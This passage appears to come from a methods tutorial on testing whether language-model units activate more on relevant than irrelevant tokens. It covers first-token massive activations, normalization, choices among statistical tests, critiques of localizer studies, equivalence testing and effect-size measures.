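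Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the earlier explanation of how the MLP does this. That explanation assumes the gate passes its input on almost unchanged, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They instead attribute the effect to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this coordinate averaged 8.8 at affected tokens, and the MLP then wrote values of about 400. Random vectors triggered the same output when their largest entry was in that coordinate, but not when it was in either of two others. The disagreement matters little for comparing activations, because the first token is exceptional under both explanations.

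The first token can still be an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention, even without huge activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with an extra normalization step after each block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Their measure of how common attention sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

Repetition can produce the same effect later in a text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that in LLaMA-2 and similar models, long runs of one token activate the neurons that enlarge the first token's vector, because the first attention layer cannot distinguish such a run from a text's first token. This is a particular problem for research on induction. Every token in the run except the first has an earlier copy and so counts as relevant, which would put the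 extreme values in the relevant group.

### What 100 first tokens do to the comparison

Suppose that the unit in the invented data set is a coordinate with a massive activation at the first token. Its activation is normally distributed with mean 0 on ordinary irrelevant tokens and mean 1 on relevant tokens, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, is then 1, and the AUC is 0.760.

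Now let the first token of each document have an activation of 1,000. These 100 tokens are all irrelevant, since nothing precedes them. They make up 0.2% of the irrelevant group, but they raise its mean from 0 to 2.04 and its standard deviation from 1 to about 45. The effect size becomes

$$d \approx \frac{1 - 2.04}{44.7} \approx -0.02.$$

With the first tokens included, the difference between the groups is no longer clear and has changed sign. The AUC falls only to 0.759, because first tokens are involved in just 0.2% of the comparisons, though the relevant token ranks lower in all of those. The kurtosis of the irrelevant group is nearly 490, compared with 3 without the first tokens.

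A significance test can mislead here. If the test estimates each group's variance separately, the z-score is about −5, which is strong evidence that relevant tokens have the lower mean. They do in the two full columns, but not once the first tokens are excluded. Massive activations can also be negative, and one in LLaMA2-7B averages about −1,500. Suppose that the first tokens have an activation of −1,000 and that the unit does not distinguish relevant tokens from the other irrelevant ones. The z-score is then about +10, and the researcher wrongly reports that the unit responds to induction when it only marks the start of the text.

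### Depth and normalization

The scale of activations also varies by layer. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, reports that the lengths of activation vectors vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer. Chen and colleagues report that the largest values jump in an early or middle layer of Qwen2.5 and then stay high, but grow gradually in Qwen3.5 and Gemma. A difference of 5 between group means may be large in one layer and negligible in another, so comparing layers requires standardised or rank-based measures.

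In addition, the next component does not read the raw vector. Most current models first apply a normalization step such as RMSNorm, which rescales a vector $h$ with $n$ coordinates to

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Before that multiplication, no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. Take a vector with 1,000 in one coordinate and values of about 1 elsewhere. RMSNorm reduces the 1,000 to 64 and the other values to about 0.06, so every other coordinate at that token almost disappears.

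Normalization does not solve the first-token problem. If the first tokens' values drop from 1,000 to 64 and ordinary tokens keep theirs, $d$ rises from −0.02 to only 0.29.

Normalizing can also create a difference. Suppose a coordinate equals 2 at every token, but the whole vector has length 64 at relevant tokens and 128 at irrelevant ones. After RMSNorm, the coordinate is 2 at relevant tokens and 1 at irrelevant ones. Raw values are appropriate for claims about what a component writes, and normalized values for claims about what later components receive.

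### Sign, zero point and the choice of axes

"More active" has a clear meaning only if the unit has a natural zero and a natural direction. Commonly used units differ in whether they have these properties.

| Unit | Can it be negative? | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron or SAE feature | No | Inactive |
| SwiGLU neuron | Yes | The neuron writes nothing |
| Length of an attention head's output | No | The head writes nothing |
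| Attention weight on a given token | No | The head takes nothing from that token |
| Coordinate of the residual stream | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| Projection onto a direction | Yes | Depends on the point chosen as origin |

A SwiGLU neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector, so negative and positive activations push the model's internal state in opposite directions. If the neuron's activation is +2 on half of the relevant tokens and −2 on the other half, its mean is zero, the same as for an inactive neuron. Comparing absolute values would detect these activations but discard their direction. Negating both $w_{\text{up}}$ and the output vector flips the sign of every activation without changing the model's computation, so the sign is informative only together with the output vector.

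Single coordinates may not be the right units for the residual stream. Rotating the axes changes every coordinate but preserves every distance between vectors, and a concept may lie along a direction that is not an axis. Inside an MLP, neurons are natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such function, although the learned constants in RMSNorm apply to individual coordinates.

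de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the axes matter in 12 language models. For each unit in one model, they found the best-correlated unit in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs, and the models' own axes also matched human brain responses and linguistic features better. An optimised rotation did better still. A residual-stream coordinate is therefore a slightly better unit than a random direction, but a search restricted to coordinates can miss concepts that lie between them.

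Massive activations also depend on the choice of axes. A random rotation would spread a value of 1,000 in one of 4,096 coordinates across all of them, with a typical magnitude of about 16 in each. The first-token problem can therefore still appear when a researcher projects activations onto a direction, but in a milder form that is harder to notice.

### Preparing the data

The table shows how different treatments affect the example with first tokens at 1,000. Winsorizing moves every value beyond a cut-off to the cut-off.

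| Treatment | Cohen's $d$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | 0.759 |
| Winsorize at 3 standard deviations from the mean | 0.12 | 0.759 |
| Apply RMSNorm (4,096 coordinates) | 0.29 | 0.759 |
| Winsorize at 3 robust standard deviations from the median | 0.98 | 0.759 |
| Drop first tokens | 1.00 | 0.760 |

The first kind of winsorizing fails because the extreme values inflate the standard deviation used to set the cut-off, so the cut-off ends up at about 136. A robust standard deviation, calculated from the median distance to the median, avoids this.

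Removing the first token restricts the claim to the rest of the text, which is usually what the researcher wants. The token to remove is the first one in the model's input. Many tokenizers insert a start marker, which takes that position, and if a researcher cuts long documents into pieces, each piece has its own first token. In models such as LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break also needs to be removed.

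SAE developers already do some of this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope and two similar collections exclude start, end and padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long). An SAE is not trained on the excluded tokens, so its features may fire there for no interpretable reason. A fourth collection, Qwen Scope, filters out vectors with large norms but does not give the threshold, so the paper tries 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. For comparing activations, a rule based on position is safer than one based on size, because a size rule selects tokens by the quantity under study, or one closely related to it, and may remove relevant tokens on which the unit is very active.

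*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) divides a coordinate's magnitude on the first token by its magnitude over all tokens. If this ratio is far above one, the first token needs separate treatment.

**Trimming and winsorizing.** Trimming removes extreme values and winsorizing caps them, so both limit the comparison to the bulk of the distribution. This is useful when a unit's extreme values are artefacts, but it can erase the activity of a sparse unit. For example, if an SAE feature fires on 0.5% of tokens, winsorizing the top 1% sets it to zero on every token.

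Rank-based measures such as the AUC need no cut-off, and a few extreme values barely change them. But they use only the order of the activations, so a unit that is slightly higher on every relevant token than on any other token gets the same score as one that is a hundred times higher. Later components respond to the size of an activation, so ranks omit information that affects the output.

**Rescaling.** Gemma Scope divides all vectors at one place in the model by the same number, which makes layers easier to compare without changing $d$ or the AUC. RMSNorm divides each token's vector by a different number and can change both, because the test then compares how large the unit is relative to the rest of the vector.

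A researcher can also average activations within each document, taking one mean over the relevant tokens and one over the irrelevant tokens. If the first tokens are excluded and the remaining activations are independent, the mean over a document's 10 relevant tokens exceeds the mean over its 489 irrelevant tokens in about 99.9% of cases. The unit still separates individual tokens with an AUC of only 0.760, so the 99.9% figure describes averages and should not support a claim about individual tokens. Including the first tokens lowers that figure to about 0.1%.

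Taking the maximum activation over a text suits a feature that needs to fire only once to matter, but it favours the larger group of tokens. With first tokens excluded, the highest of 489 activations on irrelevant tokens averages about 3.0, and the highest of 10 on relevant tokens averages about 2.5. The relevant maximum is larger in only about 23% of documents, even though the unit is one standard deviation more active on relevant tokens. Drawing 10 irrelevant tokens at random from each document before taking the maximum would make the comparison fair.

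## Tests for a single unit

After cleaning, each unit has two columns of activations, one for the 1,000 relevant tokens in the invented data set and one for the 49,000 irrelevant tokens. Tests differ in their null hypothesis, which may be that the two groups have equal averages, that a random token from either group is equally likely to have the higher activation, or that the two distributions are identical. A unit can therefore differ significantly on one test but not on another, even if both are done correctly. The standard p-values below all assume independent observations, and a later section covers what happens when tokens share a document.

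### Comparing means

Welch's t-test compares the average activation in the two groups:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $\bar x$, $s^2$ and $n$ are the mean, variance and number of observations, with subscript 1 for relevant tokens and 0 for irrelevant ones. If the two population means are equal (the null hypothesis), $t$ approximately follows a t-distribution whose shape depends on the variances and group sizes. With 1,000 relevant tokens, this distribution is nearly normal, so the usual cut-off of 1.96 applies.

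The sample means need to be approximately normally distributed, which averaging over many tokens usually ensures even if the activations themselves are not. Sparse units can be an exception. If an SAE feature fires on only five of the 1,000 relevant tokens, its mean depends on five nonzero activations and the p-value is unreliable.

Student's older t-test has the same null hypothesis but also assumes that the two groups have equal variances, which it pools into a single estimate. If the variances differ and one group is much smaller, its p-values can be badly wrong. For example, a unit's activations might follow $N(0,1)$ on irrelevant tokens and $N(0,9)$ on relevant ones, so that both means are zero but the standard deviations are 1 and 3. A SwiGLU neuron that takes large positive and negative values on relevant tokens would look roughly like this.

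The pooled variance is about 1.16, because 98% of the tokens are irrelevant. Student's test therefore uses a standard error of 0.034 instead of the correct 0.095, and it rejects the true hypothesis of equal means about 48% of the time. Welch's test rejects it about 5% of the time, as it should. But Welch's test compares only the means, so it cannot detect that the unit behaves very differently on relevant tokens.

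### Comparing order

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the activations. It pairs every relevant token with every irrelevant one and counts the pairs in which the relevant token is higher:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\Big[\mathbf 1(x_i > y_j) + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1(x_i = y_j)\Big]$$

The $x_i$ are the activations on relevant tokens and the $y_j$ those on irrelevant tokens. Dividing $U$ by the number of pairs, here 49 million, gives the AUC, which a later section treats as an effect size. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. In that case the AUC is 0.5, and without ties its standard error is

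$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} \approx 0.0092,$$

so an AUC below about 0.482 or above 0.518 is significant.

The Mann-Whitney test is a test of medians only under extra assumptions, such as two distributions of the same shape that differ by a shift, although textbooks sometimes present it as one without them. It is not a test of means either, and it can find a difference in the opposite direction from a test of means. Suppose that a unit follows $N(0,1)$ on irrelevant tokens. On 90% of relevant tokens it is slightly less active, with mean −0.3, and on the other 10% it is far more active, with mean 5. The relevant mean is higher by 0.23, and Welch's $t$ is about 3.9. But the AUC is only 0.474, because most relevant tokens rank a little lower, and the Mann-Whitney z-score is about −2.8. Both results are significant and correct. A researcher should compare means if they expect the unit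 to be very active on a minority of relevant tokens, and ranks if they expect it to be higher on a typical relevant token.

The standard error above is correct only if the distributions are identical. In the contrast between $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$, the AUC is 0.5, because a relevant activation is as likely to be far below the irrelevant ones as far above them. But the estimated AUC has a standard error of 0.0134, which is larger than the formula gives, so the Mann-Whitney test rejects about 18% of the time. A rejection is a false positive if it is used to conclude that relevant tokens tend to have higher or lower activations, but not if the conclusion is only that the distributions differ.

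The Brunner-Munzel test corrects this by estimating the standard error from the data:

$$W = \frac{\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}} - 0.5}{\sqrt{v_1/n_1 + v_0/n_0}}$$

$v_1$ is the variance, across relevant tokens, of the share of irrelevant tokens with a lower activation. The calculation for $v_0$ is the same with the two groups swapped. The null hypothesis is now only that the AUC is 0.5, so the groups' activations may differ in spread. In the same contrast, the test rejects about 5% of the time. It can't be used when every relevant activation exceeds every irrelevant one, because both variances are then zero, though a test is hardly necessary in that case.

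### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect any kind of difference between two distributions. For every value $x$, it compares the share of each group with an activation of at most $x$. These shares are the cumulative distributions $F_1$ and $F_0$, and the statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x \lvert F_1(x) - F_0(x)\rvert$$

The null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical. With the example's group sizes, a gap of about 0.043 is significant at the 0.05 level. The usual p-value assumes continuous data, so it is too large when many activations are tied at zero.

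For $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$, the largest gap occurs where the two density curves cross, at

$$x = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{4}\ln 3} \approx \pm 1.57.$$

About 94.2% of irrelevant activations are below 1.57, compared with 70.0% of relevant ones, so $D$ is about 0.24. The p-value is around $10^{-50}$, so the test easily detects a difference that the tests of means and order could not detect.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's generality makes it weaker against simple shifts. If the mean on relevant tokens is higher by 0.1 standard deviations and the distributions are otherwise the same, the true maximum gap between the cumulative distributions is only 0.040, and the test misses the shift more often than Welch's test does. It is also weak in the tails, because both cumulative distributions are close to 0 or 1 there and the gap between them cannot be large.

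The Anderson-Darling test gives the tails more weight. Instead of taking the largest gap, it adds up squared gaps over the whole range:

$$A^2 = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1+n_0}\int \frac{(F_1 - F_0)^2}{H(1-H)}\,dH$$

The Anderson-Darling test divides the squared gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions by $H(1-H)$, where $H$ is the cumulative distribution of all tokens together. This denominator is small in the tails, so gaps there count for more. Suppose a unit behaves identically in both groups except on 3% of the tokens where the circuit matters, on which it is more active than on any other token. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test depends on the largest gap, which is 0.03, and finds the difference only about a third of the time. The Anderson-Darling test almost always finds it.

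Neither test shows how the activations differ. A significant result could reflect a higher mean, a wider spread or a few extreme values, so the researcher has to plot the distributions before claiming that the unit is "more active" on relevant tokens.

### Shuffling the labels

The permutation test needs no formula for the standard error. The researcher chooses any statistic, such as the difference in means, calculates it on the real data, and then shuffles the "relevant" and "irrelevant" labels at random $B$ times, recalculating the statistic each time. The p-value is

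$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of permuted statistics at least as large as the observed one}}{B + 1}.$$

A two-sided test uses an absolute value as its statistic, such as the size of the difference. The 1 in the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the original labelling, which is one of the labellings that could have occurred. Without it, the p-value could be zero, and the test would reject true null hypotheses slightly too often. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.0001 with 10,000 shuffles, so a researcher who tests thousands of units and corrects for multiple testing needs many more shuffles.

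A permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, reassigning the labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. For independent tokens, this means that both groups have the same distribution. When tokens are grouped into documents, the shuffling has to account for that grouping, for example by exchanging labels only within a document.

A permutation test of the difference in means can reject too often when the groups have equal means but different variances, although it is often treated as assumption-free. Shuffling mixes the two groups, so every shuffled group has roughly the pooled variance. In the contrast between $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$, the test therefore makes the same error as Student's t-test and rejects about 48% of the time. Using Welch's $t$ as the statistic reduces this to about 5% in large samples, because each shuffled difference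 is then divided by its own standard error.

The table shows how often each test gives p < 0.05 in this contrast, if all tokens are independent.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | Equal means, assuming equal variances | 48% |
| Welch's t | Equal means | 5% |
| Mann-Whitney | Identical distributions | 18% |
| Brunner-Munzel | AUC of 0.5 | 5% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Identical distributions | Almost 100% |
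| Anderson-Darling | Identical distributions | Almost 100% |
| Permutation, difference in means | Identical distributions | 48% |
| Permutation, Welch's $t$ | Identical distributions (in large samples, also equal means) | 5% |

Adding more text of the same make-up would not change the 48% or the 18%, because both come from a standard error that is wrong by the same factor at any sample size.

### Testing sparse features in two parts

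An SAE feature can differ between the groups in how often it fires and in how strongly it fires, and these differences can cancel. Suppose a feature fires on 4% of relevant tokens with an average activation of 1, and on 2% of irrelevant tokens with an average of 2. The overall mean is 0.04 in both groups, so Welch's test, which compares means, will usually miss both differences.

A two-part test looks at each aspect separately:

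1. **Does it fire?** The researcher compares the shares of tokens with a non-zero activation. The null hypothesis is that the feature fires equally often in both groups. Here 40 of 1,000 relevant tokens and 980 of 49,000 irrelevant ones are non-zero, which gives a z-score of about 4.4.
2. **How strongly does it fire?** The researcher drops the zeros and compares the remaining activations with Welch's test or a rank test. With a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, Welch's $t$ is about −6.2.

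The researcher can report the two results separately or combine them by adding the squared scores. If neither aspect differs, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Here the sum is about 58, so p is below $10^{-12}$.

The Mann-Whitney test would detect only part of this. The AUC is 0.51 because the feature fires more often on relevant tokens, and the weaker firing barely affects it. About 98% of the tokens are tied at zero, so the AUC varies much less than the formula for untied data implies. The z-score is about 4.3 with a correction for ties and only 1.1 without it.

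The strength comparison includes only tokens on which the feature fires. This leaves few relevant tokens, 40 in this case, and would leave only five if the feature fired on 0.5% of relevant tokens. If a circuit makes the feature fire weakly on many additional tokens, the average strength falls even though no token's activation has decreased. A lower average is therefore not evidence that the circuit suppresses the feature.

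### Matched pairs

When each relevant token has its own near miss, the researcher can compare the two directly. In the induction example, the last "cat" in the prompt that begins with "The dog" is the control for the last "cat" in the original.

The paired t-test takes the difference $d_i$ within each pair and tests whether the mean difference is zero:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. The pairs have to be independent of one another, but the two activations within a pair do not. Pairing helps because much of the variation between prompts comes from vocabulary, length and subject, which both members share. If activations have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each condition and a correlation of $\rho$ within pairs, the variance of a difference is

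$$\sigma_d^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

With 100 pairs, a mean difference of 0.2 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the paired test gives a z-score of about 3.2. Treating the same data as two independent groups gives 1.4, which is not significant.

The other tests have paired versions too. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones have higher ranks. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero. The sign test only counts how many differences are positive, so it detects a small but consistent increase. In a paired permutation test, the researcher randomly chooses whether to swap the two labels within each pair, and a swap reverses the sign of the difference. The test is valid if swapping the labels would not change the distribution of the pair under the null hypothesis.

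### The localizer in language models

Several language-model studies calculate a t-statistic for every unit, using a method from neuroscience called a localizer. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied it to 18 models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words as target texts and 240 strings of 12 invented words as controls. For each text, they recorded the output vector of every transformer block at the last token. Each entry of these vectors is a unit, so a model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 entries has 131,072 units. They calculated Welch's $t$ for each unit and kept those with the highest positive values, up to the top 1%.

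Each observation in this design is a text, with one number per text for each unit. This avoids much of the dependence between tokens of the same document, but the test cannot show at which token within a text the unit is active, which is what a researcher comparing relevant and irrelevant tokens needs to know.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the selected units to zero in ten models. Zeroing the top 0.125% of units reduced scores on three language benchmarks, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. The method worked less well for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Specialised units appeared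 in only three of ten models for reasoning and four for theory of mind.

**Syntactic agreement.** *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to test whether different grammatical rules depend on the same units. The main data cover 67 grammatical phenomena in English, each with 1,000 minimally different pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In seven models, the researchers recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token, calculated Welch's $t$ between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1% of units.

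To check the selection, the researchers split the sentence pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected units separately on each half. The two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, compared with 1% for random sets. As a control, they repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". It still selected 1% of the units each time, but the sets from the two halves overlapped by only 1.03%. The real selections therefore reflect some consistent difference between the two kinds of sentence. But random relabelling removes every systematic difference, so this control alone cannot show that the difference is grammatical.

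Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly addressed that problem with another control. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. The units for the three types of English agreement (subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun-antecedent) overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, and with those for other grammatical phenomena by 6% to 8%. The agreement types thus share more units with one another than with other phenomena, but for some types this overlap is only slightly higher than in the word-substitution control.

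Setting the selected units to zero reduced accuracy on held-out sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop for selected units ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Phenomena whose units were selected more consistently did not show significantly larger drops, so a reliable difference in activation was a poor predictor of how much accuracy depended on the units.

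**Social reasoning.** In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They replaced the ten stories per condition with 100, which GPT-5 wrote based on materials from brain-imaging studies, and compared activations just before the model's answer. They used a paired t-test for the two of their four sets of texts that consist of matched pairs. In one pair, the same story about a bargaining game is followed by different questions. One is about what a player believes about the other player's offer, and the other is about how much money he will have.

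They kept units significant at the 0.05 level after correction, up to 1% of all units. For sets with several target and control conditions, they also tried a stricter rule from neuroscience, which scores each unit by its lowest $t$ across all pairs of conditions. This rule is meant to select units that respond more in every target condition than in every control. As written, the formula ranks units by the absolute value of this score, so a unit that is much less active in a single target condition than in a control can also rank highly, because its lowest $t$ is large and negative.

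Tsvilodub and colleagues checked the selected units by setting aside a tenth of the texts at a time and running a new t-test on the activations from that tenth. The activations differed significantly in at least eight of ten rounds for the simple rule and in five to seven for the stricter rule.

Across 20 models, setting the theory-of-mind units to zero reduced performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, on the scale of the statistical model. Zeroing control units, whose activation hardly differed between conditions, reduced performance about three quarters as much, so the differences were only 0.06 and 0.07. These differences came mainly from texts about false beliefs and bargaining games. The paper calls its evidence for shared units suggestive, which seems fair given how small the differences are.

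*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary results from tests of the reasoning and theory-of-mind localizers on 11 language models and five models that also process images. Removing the top 1% of units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random units or the bottom 1%. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the bottom units hurt significantly more.

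The paper's formula ranks units by $t$ with the sign included, so the bottom units are those more active on the control texts. In the arithmetic localizer, these units respond more to easy problems than to hard ones. A model may well need them for mathematics, although the paper describes them as the least involved in the task. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose units with a $t$ close to zero as a more neutral control.

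### What absolute values change

With absolute values, the test compares how far a unit's activations are from zero, in either direction, on relevant and irrelevant tokens. In the example with $N(0,1)$ activations on irrelevant tokens and $N(0,9)$ on relevant ones, this turns the difference in spread into a difference in means, with a mean absolute activation of 0.80 on irrelevant tokens and 2.39 on relevant ones. Welch's $t$ rises from about zero to about 28, and the AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.80.

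Absolute values can also hide a difference. A unit that is always +1 on relevant tokens and −1 on irrelevant ones separates the groups perfectly, but its absolute value is 1 everywhere. If a unit averages −99 on relevant tokens and −100 on irrelevant ones, taking absolute values reverses the direction of the difference.

Comparing absolute activations makes sense for a SwiGLU neuron, where zero means that the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Kryvosheieva and colleagues mainly used this comparison on coordinates of the residual stream itself, where zero has no particular meaning. There, a high $t$ shows that a coordinate is further from zero on grammatical sentences, but the coordinate may not be more involved in processing them.

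### Ranking is not testing

Some of the localizer studies keep a fixed share of units with the highest t-statistics, and others keep the units whose t-statistics pass a significance threshold.

| Study | Texts compared | Units kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | 240 and 240 | Highest $t$, up to 1% |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 1,000 and 1,000 per phenomenon | Top 1% by $t$ of absolute values |
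| Jamaa and colleagues | 10 and 10, or 100 and 100 | Top 1% by $t$ |
| Rathi and colleagues | 160 and 160 | All with p < 0.05 after correction |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 100 per condition | Significant units, at most 1% |

Ranking units does not test a null hypothesis, so it always produces a top 1%, even when no unit differs between the conditions, as happened with the randomly labelled sentences. A significance threshold can select no units, but with enough text it can select most of the network, because even tiny differences become significant.

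*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) runs a Welch's t-test on each neuron, keeps the 5% with the highest $t$ in each module, and describes these as neurons that "significantly and reliably activate" for grammatical sentences. This selection rule guarantees neither property, since the top 5% could include neurons whose difference is not significant. Showing significance would require a threshold corrected for the number of neurons, and showing reliability would require repeating the test on new sentences.

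Ranking by $t$ is closer to ranking by effect size. When both groups have the same variance,

$$t = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1+n_0}},$$

where $d$ is Cohen's $d$. All units see the same texts, so the square root is the same for each of them. With 240 texts per group it is about 11, and a $t$ of 5.5 corresponds to a difference of half a standard deviation.

This equivalence does not hold when the groups differ greatly in size and spread. With 1,000 relevant and 49,000 irrelevant tokens, the standard error in Welch's $t$ depends almost entirely on the spread among relevant tokens. A unit with a mean difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on relevant tokens has a $t$ of about 32. A unit with a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has a $t$ of about 21. The second unit ranks lower, despite its larger mean difference, because its activations vary more across relevant tokens.

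Pairing affects the ranking too. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used an unpaired test on sentences that came in minimal pairs. An unpaired test favours units whose difference is large relative to the variation across all sentences. A paired $t$-test would favour units that change consistently within pairs, even if their activation depends heavily on what the sentence is about. Consistent change within pairs seems closer to what minimal pairs are meant to detect.

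### When the test finds nothing

A non-significant result may only mean that the difference is too small for the data to detect. To show that the difference is negligible, the researcher has to set a limit on what counts as negligible and test whether the difference falls within it.

An equivalence test reverses the usual roles. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is now that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other:

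$$H_0: \lvert\mu_1 - \mu_0\rvert \ge \Delta$$

The most common equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One tests the null hypothesis that the difference is $-\Delta$ or less, and the other tests the null hypothesis that it is $+\Delta$ or more. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 0.05 level, the researcher concludes that the difference is within the margin. This happens exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

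With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations in the invented data set, the test shows equivalence about 86% of the time if the true difference is zero. With only 100 relevant tokens, it could never show equivalence, because the 90% interval would extend about 0.16 standard deviations to each side of the estimate, too wide to fit inside the margin. An ordinary test on those 100 tokens would usually be non-significant, and a careless reader might take that as proof that the unit does not respond to induction.

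A statistically significant difference can also pass this test. With 1,000 documents, the 90% interval for an observed difference of 0.05 standard deviations is about 0.03 to 0.07, well within the margin.

Several conclusions in the localizer studies would need an equivalence test. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues checked whether scores across their ten models were normally distributed and took p-values above 0.05 as confirmation. With so few values, a normality test would detect only severe departures from normality.

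Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that removing theory-of-mind units would not reduce general language ability, and counted the prediction as supported because they found no credible decrease. The estimated decrease was 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.35. That interval includes the decreases they found for theory of mind (0.25) and pragmatics (0.30). The data are therefore compatible both with no damage to general language ability and with as much damage as in the two social tasks.

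Jamaa and colleagues found that ablating the top units did not have a significantly larger effect than ablating random ones, but with 11 models on some benchmarks and five on others, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. An interval for the difference between the two ablations, compared with a margin chosen beforehand, would show whether the localizer had failed or the experiment was too small to tell.

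## Measuring how large the difference is

A researcher has to choose how to measure the difference before setting the margin for an equivalence test. Some measures compare average activations, others compare ranks or how often the unit fires, and some also depend on how rare the relevant tokens are. Changing the measure can therefore change which of two units shows the larger difference.

### Differences in means

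The raw difference $\bar x_1 - \bar x_0$ is how much higher the unit's average activation is on relevant tokens than on irrelevant ones, measured on the activation's own scale. It works well for comparing one unit across two data sets, but not for comparing units with different scales.

Cohen's $d$, already used in earlier examples, divides the raw difference by the pooled standard deviation $s_p$:

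$$d = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_0}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}$$

Pooling the two standard deviations assumes that both groups have a similar spread. *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* describes an alternative, Glass's delta, which divides by the standard deviation of the comparison group alone, because a treatment may change how much people vary. For activations, the natural comparison group is the tokens where the circuit does not matter.

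The choice matters when the spreads differ. Suppose a unit follows $N(0,1)$ on irrelevant tokens and $N(2,9)$ on relevant ones, so the means differ by 2.

| Divide the difference by | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of irrelevant tokens (Glass's delta) | 2.00 |
| Pooled standard deviation (Cohen's $d$) | 1.86 |
| Square root of the average of the two variances | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation of relevant tokens | 0.67 |

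Cohen's $d$ is close to Glass's delta here because 98% of the tokens are irrelevant, so they largely determine the pooled standard deviation. If the researcher kept only 1,000 irrelevant tokens, $d$ for the same unit would drop to 0.89. A reported $d$ should therefore come with the group sizes and both standard deviations.

Dividing by the spread also removes information. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses $d$ to compare training runs. It notes that $d$ measures how cleanly two groups separate, not how much the difference matters, so it also reports raw differences where they matter. A few extreme values can also shrink $d$ to almost zero, as the first tokens did earlier.

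### The chance of ranking higher

If both groups are normal, the AUC depends only on their means and variances:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With equal variances, the AUC formula becomes $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, but this shortcut can give the wrong value if the variances differ. The unit in the table has a $d$ of 1.86, for which the shortcut gives an AUC of 0.91 instead of the correct 0.74.

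Cliff's delta is the probability that a random relevant token has a higher activation than a random irrelevant one, minus the probability that it has a lower one. It equals $2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1$ and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means neither group tends to have higher activations. The rank-biserial correlation for two independent groups is the same number, so reporting either measure alongside AUC adds no information.

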